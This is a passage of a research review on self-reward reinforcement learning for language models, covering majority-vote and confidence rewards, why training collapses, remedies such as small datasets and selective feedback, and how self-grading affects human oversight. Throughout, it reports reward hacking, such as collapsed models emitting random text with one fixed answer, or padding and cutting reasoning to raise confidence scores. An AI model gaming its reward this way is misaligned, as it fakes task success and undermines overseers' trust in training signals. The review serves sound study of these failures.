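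Reinforcement learning on the log-probability also works in theory, but only if the model's most probable answer is clearly more probable than the second. If the two are almost tied, they receive almost the same reward, and training hardly separates them. However, a version designed to explore unusual answers can succeed for some classes of models even when *C* is very large.

Fu and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to repeated rounds. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

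These theorems are hard to apply literally to long solutions, because each long solution has a tiny probability, which makes *C* extremely large. Huang and colleagues therefore also give a looser definition that includes answers nearly as probable as the most probable one.

The theorems also don't establish whether the most probable answer is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this experimentally by sampling up to 50 answers per question and keeping the most probable one. This beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Taking more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was poor at the task or because the most probable answers were too short to include the necessary reasoning.

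Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. The comparison is with the original model choosing its most probable token at each step. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so correct answers were still used in deciding when to stop training.

Sharpening needn't continue until one answer remains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, train a model towards a fixed power of its original distribution:

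$$\pi_{\alpha}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{0}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Raising the model's probabilities to a power α above 1 makes probable answers more probable, and an α below 1 makes the model more varied. In both cases the answers keep the same order of probability. In practice the method also corrects for length, so this order is certain to hold only among answers of equal length.

The order of final answers can still change. Suppose four different solutions, each with probability 10%, end in 12, and one solution with probability 35% ends in 15. Hundreds of rare solutions share the remaining 25%. With α = 2, the four solutions that end in 12 have a combined weight of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, while the one that ends in 15 has 0.1225. The most likely final answer changes from 12 to 15. Majority voting counts only final answers, so it would reinforce 12.

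### Why the first majority tends to win

What happens to the vote in that example follows from the theorem by He and colleagues on majority voting. Let *p* be the total probability of all rollouts that end in the majority answer. An update that reaches its exact optimum raises *p* to

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With β = 1, the example develops as follows if 15 is the correct answer:

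| Full updates | 12 (wrong) | 15 (right) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A five-point lead at the start is enough to decide the outcome. After three updates, a sample of 64 rollouts would still contain the right answer 93% of the time, but that answer would have almost no chance of winning the vote. In the limit, the model gives only the original majority answer, and the solutions that lead to it keep the relative proportions they had at the start.

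The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote. This is far from certain when the vote is close and there are only eight rollouts, the number He and colleagues use in most of their training. In the example, 15 gets more votes than 12 in about 36% of groups of eight, so luck in the early rounds can determine which answer training favors. With 1,024 rollouts, the chance falls to about 3%. He and colleagues used 1,024 when they tested the assumption on four problems. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps.

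The formula also makes each new policy the reference for the next update. If the KL penalty instead keeps the original model as its reference, the optimum is the same in every round, and the share of 12 stops at 0.64. When the penalty is weak, the choice of reference makes little practical difference, since with β = 0.1 the share can exceed 0.999 even with a fixed reference.

In the main text, He and colleagues' theorem assumes only that the majority share rises at every update. That isn't enough to prove that the share reaches 1, since the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on keeps rising but never passes 0.60. Their full proof uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. The result then holds, but training can take many more rounds than the table suggests.

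For rewards based on an answer's probability, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument without a complete proof. They leave out self-certainty because a less probable answer can score higher on it.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also looked for this pattern in practice. They picked 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one for 100 passes. The reward was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so the experiment tests sharpening in general, not the voting theorem itself.

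When the model always picked the most probable token, training changed whether its answer was right on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred. With so few problems, the true rate of change could be from about 3% to 31%, but the result fits the view that training mostly strengthens preferences the model already has.

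Sharpening can also explain the three exceptions. On the two problems that improved, the model's usual answer was wrong, but its most confident rollout was right most of the time. On the problem that got worse, the most confident rollout kept switching between right and wrong.

In a second experiment, He et al. chose six problems on which the most confident rollout was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. As expected, the copies became more certain of their mistakes, but they also began to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. This result is harder to explain by looking at each problem separately.

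These two test problems had also improved in the first experiment, so the model was already more confident in the right answer to each. The experiment shows that sharpening on one problem can spread to another, but not that training on wrong answers can correct the model's answer to a problem it gets confidently wrong.

He and colleagues then trained with majority votes on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had risen. The gain can't have come from correct votes on the training problems. Better formatting could explain some of it, since even rewarding any boxed answer can raise a Qwen model's score.

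### Why wrong votes can cancel

The theorem treats each prompt as if it had its own policy. Wilson and colleagues argue that much of the success of majority voting comes from the weights that all prompts share. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a prompt came from that prompt's own reward, and the rest came from the other prompts in the batch.

A wrong vote therefore matters mainly for its effect on the batch's total update. Suppose each of 256 prompts pushes the weights one unit east, the direction that gold labels favour, and 64 of them have wrong votes that each add a push of five units at right angles to east. If these wrong pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to only about √64 × 5 = 40 units, against 256 units east. If the same 64 pushes all point north, they add up to 320 units, and the weights move further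 north than east.

Wilson and colleagues split the voting update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E,\qquad E\perp G_{\text{gold}},\qquad R=\frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert}$$

The shrinkage *s* is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the voting update. It slows training but doesn't change its direction. The misdirection *R* turns the update away from the gold one.

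Labels that are wrong at random shrink the average update without changing its direction. If each gold reward has a 20% chance of being flipped, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference between them falls from 1 to 0.6, so the average update is 60% of its original size.

For errors in general, misdirection depends on how well the errors line up across prompts:

$$R^{2}=\varepsilon\,\frac{a_e^{2}}{a_g^{2}}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

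*B* is the number of prompts, ε is the share of prompts whose majority vote is wrong, and *a_e* and *a_g* are the typical sizes of one prompt's error and gold gradient. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far errors and gold gradients from different prompts point the same way. If ρ_e is zero, *R* shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong, but if ρ_e is above zero, a larger batch can't bring *R* below a fixed level.

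To measure this, the researchers stored a compressed gradient for every rollout and computed the update each reward would have produced from the same rollouts. Even two gold updates differ if they come from different prompts, so a raw comparison would understate how closely voting and gold updates agree. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, gold updates from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.842 with each other, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine was 0.831 between voting updates and 0.834 between voting and gold updates. Dividing 0.834 by the square root of 0.842 × 0.831 corrects for the noise from the choice of prompts and gives a cosine of about 1.

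The corrected cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models tested, three Qwen and two Llama. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. Errors from different prompts were no better aligned than the gradients from a random reward.

Deliberately damaged labels show how much the pattern of errors matters. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold update for several rewards, all on the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

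| Reward | Rollouts with a wrong reward | Cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Gold labels, some flipped by a shared rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Gold labels, more flipped by the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | | 0.97 |
| Answer length | | −0.42 |

The shared rule flipped the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, so it favoured short answers on every prompt. With 20% of labels wrong, this ruined an update that random errors left intact. Self-certainty has a milder form of this problem because it favours confident answers on every prompt. On the two Llama models, its cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79 after the adjustment for length.

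The near-perfect result for voting covers only prompts on which some rollouts were right and others wrong, which was 164 of the 256 prompts in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. When no rollout is right, gold labels give no update, while voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. With all 256 prompts included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Voting therefore adds a good deal of movement that gold labels would not produce, though most of it seems to have no common direction.

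Voting also worked better with votes from the current model than with votes from the model before training. At step 20 of training, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's rollouts with the untrained model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of prompts, almost as often as the current model's 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current votes.

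### What the vote repairs, and what it misses

If wrong votes cancel, training should correct some of the model's wrong majority answers. Wilson and colleagues tested this on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training with votes on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66.

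Some majorities change just because the sample changes. The rate of change was 7% between two halves of the same sample, compared with 20% after training. Both rates come from small counts, so the difference is less precise than it looks. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong after training.

The theorem can't account for such repairs, because it assumes that the majority answer to a prompt never changes. The repairs are still consistent with the data-processing inequality. A model may be able to use a method on many problems but fail to apply it to others. Training on the problems where it succeeds can make the method more common in its answers to all problems, which corrects some wrong majority answers.

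Gold labels still did better. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of training changed the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rollouts as follows:

| Model | maj@64 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.747 |
| Trained with majority votes | 0.772 |
| Trained with gold labels | 0.845 |

Voting achieved about a quarter of the gain from gold labels by this measure. On single answers the gains were nearly equal, at 24 points for voting and 26 for gold labels. Voting mostly made the model give its existing majority answer more reliably, as He and colleagues would expect.

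A larger batch probably won't close the gap. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts left voting about four points behind on the hardest problems after ten steps, although the uncertainty range included no difference. Two updates can point in almost the same direction at every step and still lead to different models if the small differences add up.

There are signs that voting errors build on one another. Over nine steps, the errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold updates. They accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the useful signal. The difference between the voting reward and true accuracy also grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run trained on votes, while it hardly changed in the run trained on gold labels. Some wrong majorities were getting stronger while others improved.

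### What longer runs would decide

The two accounts partly agree. When a model trains on a single problem, the batch contains no other problems to offset a wrong vote, so Wilson and colleagues would also expect the training to reinforce mistakes. Similarly, He and colleagues found that training on some problems improves performance on others.

They differ over what limits the method. If training reinforces wrong majority answers on each prompt separately, the risk comes from reusing prompts, and a steady supply of new ones should help. If errors become correlated across prompts, new prompts and larger batches will not be enough, because each batch will push the model in the same wrong direction.

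The runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted only 26 steps and used one model, so they can't show which of these happens. If the growth rates they measured held for ten times as many steps, the ratio of accumulated error to signal would fall to about two-thirds of its earlier value, and training would remain stable. But some longer runs fail. In an experiment by He and colleagues with about 17,000 problems, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, before any problem could have repeated. Repetition can't explain that failure, so the updates from some problems must have damaged the answers to others.

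A decisive experiment would train the same model with votes in two separate runs, one on a stream of new problems and the other on a small, repeated set. It would measure how closely the errors align throughout training and compare the results with a matching run on gold labels. If alignment rises before accuracy falls even on new problems, the cancellation of errors that protects short runs is temporary.

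## Why does self-reward training break down, and what delays it?

In longer training runs, accuracy usually rises for a while and then falls, even as the self-reward keeps going up. When the decline starts, and what the failed answers look like, depends on the model, the reward and the settings.

### A rise, then a fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. One run used majority votes as the reward, and another used gold labels. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 answers to each question.

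At first, training on votes worked as well as training on gold labels, and at times better. Then accuracy fell, even though the rollouts agreed with one another more and more. The share of rewards that matched those gold labels would have given also fell.

To find out whether better settings could prevent this, the researchers varied four of them for each of five self-rewards. Nearly every run still declined eventually. For voting, the settings had these effects:

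| Setting | Effect on training with votes |
|---|---|
| Weight updates per batch of rollouts | With 64 updates, collapse within 20 steps; with one, the most stable training |
| Rollouts per problem | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; with 8 or fewer, none in one pass through the data |
| Sampling temperature | Below 1.0, unstable labels; at 1.2, longer stability but a lower peak |
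| KL penalty with β = 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |

A combination of the most stable settings postponed collapse to about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Many updates on one batch do harm because the votes come from the model as it was before the first update and soon go out of date. The harm from extra rollouts is more surprising, since a larger sample gives a more reliable vote. He et al. think the extra rollouts strengthen the signal for the majority answer and so speed up sharpening. Chance may also play a part, because with only eight rollouts a close runner-up sometimes wins the vote, which slows the growth of the leading answer.

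The KL penalty had a weak effect, but this is little evidence about KL penalties in general because β was only 0.005. At that value, the optimum multiplies the probability of a rewarded answer by e^(1/β), or about 10⁸⁷, before rescaling, so the penalty barely limits how far training can move the model. With β = 0.5, the factor would be only 7.4, but the model could also learn much less from its rewards.

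### Three more experiments

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems per step. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the training problems came from MATH or from 919 older AIME questions, voting roughly matched the best results with gold labels. When they came from DAPO, accuracy with voting peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with gold labels, then fell while the gold-label run kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to the same collapse.

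The collapsed model earned the full reward without doing mathematics. It wrote an essentially random string of tokens and then gave the same final answer to almost any question, so its rollouts all matched the majority answer. The self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped when accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks, which a small validation set with gold labels can identify.

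Confidence rewards usually fail sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, using self-certainty, average token entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Each update used 128 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Accuracy generally rose for fewer than 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from the models following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the required format. Later, the models made less use of words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a correction or a further step in an argument.

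Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' low entropy, which leaves less uncertainty for the reward to remove. To test this, they mixed the weights of the base model and the tuned model in varying proportions and trained the mixtures with self-certainty as the reward. He and colleagues object that high entropy doesn't predict success, because the base models in their experiments started with more entropy and collapsed sooner than versions fine-tuned on worked examples. The two findings are compatible, since a model with high entropy may have more to gain at first and still fail earlier.

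In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues studied programming instead of mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from the larger DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on 6,753 programming problems. Four runs each used a different confidence reward, and a fifth used test cases. They left out voting because two correct programs can look different, which makes agreement hard to define without running the programs.

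On LiveCodeBench, the run with test cases reached 15.4% after 100 steps. Token entropy briefly did better, peaking at 16.6% at step 30. Self-certainty peaked at about 15.2% at step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. In a related comparison that allowed longer answers during training, the model reached 15.2% with a random reward but only 14.5% with the best confidence reward.

These studies use batches of different sizes, so the number of problems a model had seen is a fairer measure than the number of steps:

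| Experiment | Best accuracy at | Problems seen by then | Problems in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, voting on DAPO | Steps 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 | 17,398 |
| *No Free Lunch*, confidence | Before step 20 | Fewer than 2,560 | 7,500 |
| Jin and colleagues, confidence | Steps 30–50 | 1,920–3,200 | 6,753 |

In each case, accuracy peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the problems, so accuracy can decline even when no problem is repeated. For voting, this is another sign that wrong votes don't always cancel out, though the evidence comes from a single run.

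### How different rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five self-rewards on the same model and problems, tuning the settings for each one separately:

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | It scores only the final answer, so the wording earns nothing |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | It pushes less directly towards the most probable tokens |
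| Raw probability | Very short answers | Every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities |
| Average log-probability | Repetition | Predictable extra tokens raise the average |
| Average token entropy | Repetition | Repeated tokens lower the average entropy |

All four rewards in Jin and colleagues' code experiments are averages, which should favour padding. Yet by step 100 the answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while answers in the run with test cases still averaged about 5,300. With 16 rollouts per problem, answers under three of the four rewards later grew to about 8,000 tokens or more by steps 150 to 170, close to the limit of 8,192.

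Leaving out the reasoning and adding repetitive text both raise a solution's average log-probability. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −0.4, followed by 200 tokens of code at −0.05. Its overall average is −0.34. Leaving out the reasoning raises the average to −0.05. Keeping the reasoning and adding 3,000 repetitive tokens at −0.01 raises it to −0.10. Neither change improves the program, and leaving out the reasoning probably makes it worse. Which change training produces seems to depend on details such as the number of rollouts.

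Confidence also became a less useful sign of correctness. After 105 steps, the models trained on confidence assigned higher confidence to both their correct and incorrect programs, with a smaller gap between them. Confidence still distinguished correct from incorrect programs more clearly in the model trained with test cases.

Further training with test cases can undo some of this damage. Jin and colleagues took models from different points in the self-reward runs and trained them for 40 more steps with test cases. Starting from step 50 of the self-certainty run, the model reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as a model trained with test cases throughout. Starting from step 105, it reached only 12.0%. The token-entropy model recovered much better, reaching 14.8% from step 105. None of these starting points gave a clear advantage over using test cases from the beginning. In mathematics,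 by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that a pass with self-certainty made later training on gold labels more effective. An early self-reward phase could still reduce the number of tests that need to be written.

### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Simple sharpening doesn't explain why training on the same problem would first help and then hurt. If the leading answer is wrong, voting should strengthen it from the start. Part of the explanation is that scores are averaged over many problems. Better formatting raises the score on all of them early on, which can hide the losses from strengthened wrong answers.

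A confidence reward can also cause a rise and a fall on a single problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, prove this with a small example. A model starts its answer with one of three tokens. Answers that start with C are right, and those that start with B or W are wrong. The model is least certain about what comes after B and most certain about what comes after W. Self-certainty therefore gives B a bonus of 0, C a bonus of 1 and W a bonus of 2. If *d* is the bonus, training changes the probability of each starting token to

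$$p_\theta(b)\;\propto\;p_0(b)\,e^{\,d_b\theta}$$

where θ starts at 0 and grows as training continues. With starting probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, the model develops like this:

| θ | B (wrong) | C (right) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

The right answer, C, becomes more common at first because it gets a higher reward than the common wrong answer, B. But another wrong answer, W, gets an even higher reward and eventually becomes common enough to displace C. Average self-certainty keeps rising even as C declines. A developer who looked only at the early steps would conclude that the reward worked.

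The proof covers one prompt, two-token answers and training without a KL penalty. It shows that a confidence reward can produce this reversal, but it does not show that rare, overconfident answers caused the failures in the larger experiments.

### Small training sets

The most reliable protection in He and colleagues' experiments was to train on very few problems. They trained with majority-vote rewards on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the comparison between 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds, only the runs on 512 collapsed, and all of them did.

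Training went through each problem in the smallest set 600 times, but through those in the largest set little more than once. Repetition therefore can't be the main cause of collapse, at least for voting.

He and colleagues suggest that small, local changes to a model's weights can make it certain of a few answers, whereas training on thousands of problems forces a general change in how it writes. As evidence, they report that the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence from the original of only 0.057 after 600 steps, while the model trained on 512 problems had twice that.

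Another explanation is that GRPO makes no update when the rollouts' vote is unanimous. In the 32-problem run, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, so training on a small set may largely stop before it can do much damage. With many problems, a single answer to give to every question may also be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones.

If that is right, small training sets should protect less well against confidence rewards, which still differ slightly when the rollouts agree. Jin and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They trained directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems with confidence rewards. The model declined more slowly than on the larger training set, with answers becoming much shorter around step 70. But accuracy on those problems with the self-certainty reward fell from 16% to 10%. The test isn't decisive, because 279 lies between the set sizes that were stable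 with voting and those that weren't.

Test-time training often uses a small set of problems anyway. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024. In an otherwise similar run on DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell, as before. This helps explain why TTRL, which trained on exams as small as AIME's 30 problems, reported stable gains. However, TTRL also reported large gains on the 500 problems of MATH-500, almost as many as the 512 that caused collapse in these experiments. How small the set must be probably depends on how difficult the problems are and how long training lasts.

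Another comparison by He and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the length of training also varied. After one pass, they saw clear reward hacking on sets of 40,000 and 56,000 problems but not on sets of 8,000 and 17,000. A pass through 56,000 problems takes seven times as many updates as a pass through 8,000, so longer training could explain the difference.

A limit of about a hundred problems is acceptable for adapting a model to one exam or narrow task. But the main reason to train without labels is to use ever more unlabelled data, and the limit prevents that.

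### Updating only on clear cases

A rollout can have high average self-certainty because of a few very certain stretches of text. To address this, Lu and colleagues' Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) rewards a rollout only if it is more certain than competing rollouts over almost its entire length.

The method sorts each rollout's tokens from most to least certain and averages the self-certainty within each of ten 100-token groups, spread evenly over this ranking. One rollout beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten groups. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others (six of seven in a group of eight) and 0 otherwise. If no rollout qualifies, the model isn't updated on that problem. SIF also leaves out rollouts of fewer than 550 tokens, so the model can't earn a reward with very short answers.

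Lu and colleagues trained three small models for one pass through MATH, or 115 steps. With plain self-certainty, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on validation problems was 73.4% at step 30 and zero at step 80, although its average self-certainty had risen from 55.0 to 61.5. SIF avoided this failure. The table gives average accuracy over 12 tests in mathematics and science:

| Model | Before training | SIF, best checkpoint | SIF, last checkpoint |
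|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 26.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 46.6% | 45.3% |

The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy on validation problems, so the last checkpoint can score slightly higher on these tests.

Simpler versions of the idea failed. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain rollouts in each group of eight raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 75.9%, but it fell to 6.1% by the end of training. Ignoring a random 40% of the rollouts slowed the decline, but accuracy still ended at 15.1%. SIF's advantage therefore comes from how it chooses rollouts, not just from using fewer of them or giving all-or-nothing rewards.

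Experiments so far show only that SIF postpones collapse, and Lu and colleagues offer no proof that it stays stable. In one analysis, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end with SIF, compared with a fall from 68.6% to 24.6% with plain self-certainty. A run of 115 steps is also short, since the most stable form of voting trained for 1,000 steps without collapsing. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high as He and colleagues did, which may have made plain self-certainty fail unusually fast.

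### Other changes to the reward

Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model provides a simple test for other remedies. If a model that gives every question the same answer would still earn the highest reward under a remedy, that remedy can delay collapse but can't rule it out.

Voting across reworded questions, as in Co-Reward, gives full reward to a model that gives the same answer to every question, because that answer matches the majority for both the original question and the reworded one. Rewording could still delay collapse by breaking up some wrong majorities earlier in training.

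Penalties for low agreement, such as those in RESTRAIN, have a similar limit. They could slow the growth of wrong majority answers while agreement is still low, but a collapsed model gives the same answer every time, so the penalty never applies to it.

To offset the loss of variety, novelty rewards give extra credit to rollouts that differ from the rest of their group. How well this works must depend on how difference is measured. The collapsed model's answers consisted of random text followed by a fixed result, so they would earn a high novelty reward based on wording as well as the reward for agreement. A useful measure has to recognise different lines of reasoning, which is much harder than comparing wording.

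Tool-checked votes are more promising. A program runs the calculations in each solution, and solutions that pass count for more in the vote, so answers without a valid calculation lose influence. But the program doesn't check whether the calculation suits the problem. If the problem is 17 + 24 and most rollouts compute 17 × 24, the program will confirm 408. The program also provides feedback from outside the model, so any gain in stability comes partly from giving up pure self-reward.

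These conclusions follow from how each reward works. Only long training runs could measure how much time each remedy gains.

### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues also found that models that take longer to collapse under majority voting tend to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels, so the time to collapse can help predict that gain. They measure this time by the Model Collapse Step, the step at which less than 1% of the rewards from voting match those from gold labels.

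That threshold is extreme, because a model below 1% has a wrong majority on more than 99% of problems. Even when the majority is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer earns nothing from either reward, so its rewards still match. The match on a problem falls to zero only when the majority is wrong and no rollout gives a different wrong answer.

The researchers measured the step at which each of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families collapsed, and compared it with how much the model improved on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with gold labels. Models that collapsed later improved more. The collapse step predicted improvement better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and unlike pass@k, it can't be inflated by lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

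To get the result faster, He and colleagues chose unstable settings, with 64 weight updates per batch. The seven models then collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, and their ranking stayed much the same. The researchers estimate that these 662 steps used 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven models with gold labels took 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. The estimate assumes 32 problems per step. With 64 problems per step, the default in their other experiments, the ratio would be about 2.8.

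A developer could use such a test to choose between base models, but the evidence for it is thin. The seven results form two clusters, with three models failing within 22 steps and four lasting more than 110. A strong correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these clusters, and the improvements were measured on an exam with only 30 problems. He et al. also describe the measure as needing no gold labels. Training needs none, but the measure is defined by comparing rewards with gold labels, so someone must have the answers to detect collapse. Agreement among rollouts could perhaps serve as a substitute, but it wouldn't distinguish a collapsed model from one that agrees on right answers.

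### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that breakdown is inevitable and that settings change only its timing, but their results are less uniform. With majority voting on DAPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were almost all wrong by step 200, while more than 80% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's rewards stayed correct throughout the run. Self-certainty remained steady with every number of rollouts they tried, but it improved the model very little.

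Other studies have exceptions too. In *No Free Lunch*, Qwen2.5-Math kept improving as training continued. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed between the tenth update with self-certainty and the end of a full pass through the training data. The clearest exception is from Jin and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. With self-certainty, the model reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% when trained with test cases, and it still had this lead when the run ended at step 105. On a newer version, the two methods were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

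These exceptions show that self-reward training doesn't always collapse quickly, but they don't rule out a later collapse. Most of the runs ended after one pass through the data or about a hundred steps, and voting also looked healthy at that stage in He and colleagues' most stable setting. The exceptions are also specific to the reward and task. The distilled DeepSeek model that stayed stable with votes in mathematics collapsed with confidence rewards in programming.

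The evidence supports the claim that long training on many problems with a weak KL penalty usually ends in collapse, but not that collapse is inevitable. The strongest argument for inevitability is that a model can earn a perfect score for agreement by giving the same answer to every question, so the reward doesn't favour doing the mathematics over this shortcut. Collapse is therefore always possible, and long runs tend to drift towards it. But a strong KL penalty could keep the model from reaching the shortcut, as could a training set small enough for updates to run out, though both also limit what the model can learn.

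It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Apart from a 14-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained briefly with self-certainty, the models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. Size also has no consistent effect within this range. He and colleagues found that larger models failed sooner, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model collapsing before the 1.7-billion one. Jin and colleagues had their best result with a 4-billion-parameter model, but their 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed much as the smallest one did. A larger model's majority answers may be correct more often at the start, which should delay collapse, but the model may also find the shortcut faster.

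## What happens to human oversight when a model grades itself?

The experiments on collapse used problems with known answers, so the researchers could see when training had gone wrong. But developers of large models use self-grading mainly where no answer key exists, as in creative writing, advice and written proofs. Human oversight here means that people can notice and correct a model that is learning the wrong standard. How far self-grading weakens oversight depends on who set the standard and whether anybody checks how the model applies it.

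### Self-grading in large systems

Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the clearest documented cases of a model grading itself. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the rewards for mathematics, code and logic puzzles came from answer keys and programs. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compared pairs of its own answers, and these comparisons determined the reward.

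People still set much of the standard. Moonshot first used preference data to train K2 as a judge. The company wrote general rubrics on clarity, conversation and objectivity, and its data team added others for particular kinds of request. Two more rules target reward hacking by forbidding an answer to open with praise for the user or to explain why it is a good answer. The second rule stops K2 from earning reward by promoting its own answers. However, K2 may weigh all but the mandatory rubrics against its own "internal priors", so the written rules don't fully determine its verdicts.

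During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program could check. Learning to recognise wrong solutions was meant to make the model a better judge of essays too. That is plausible for factual errors and bad arguments, but less so for values, because a program can't test how blunt or cautious an answer should be. Moonshot's K2 ranked fifth in a public comparison based on more than 3,000 blind votes. That ranking is for the finished model, so we can't tell from it how much self-grading contributed.

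The same report describes a flaw in the rubrics. They penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer, so K2 may overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous. People wrote this mistake into the rubrics, and the model applied it to its own answers throughout training. Because the rule was written down, people could find it by reading, whereas a preference that exists only in a model's weights is much harder to find.

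*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system with no conventional reward model. On tasks without a simple check, the model being trained grades its own rollouts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It calls the scoring "highly robust" but gives no supporting figures in its description of the method.

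DeepSeek used self-grading to train separate specialist models, then trained the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. A bias that a specialist learned from its own grades can therefore pass to the final model, even though the final model never receives those grades as a reward.

### Handing over the marking in stages

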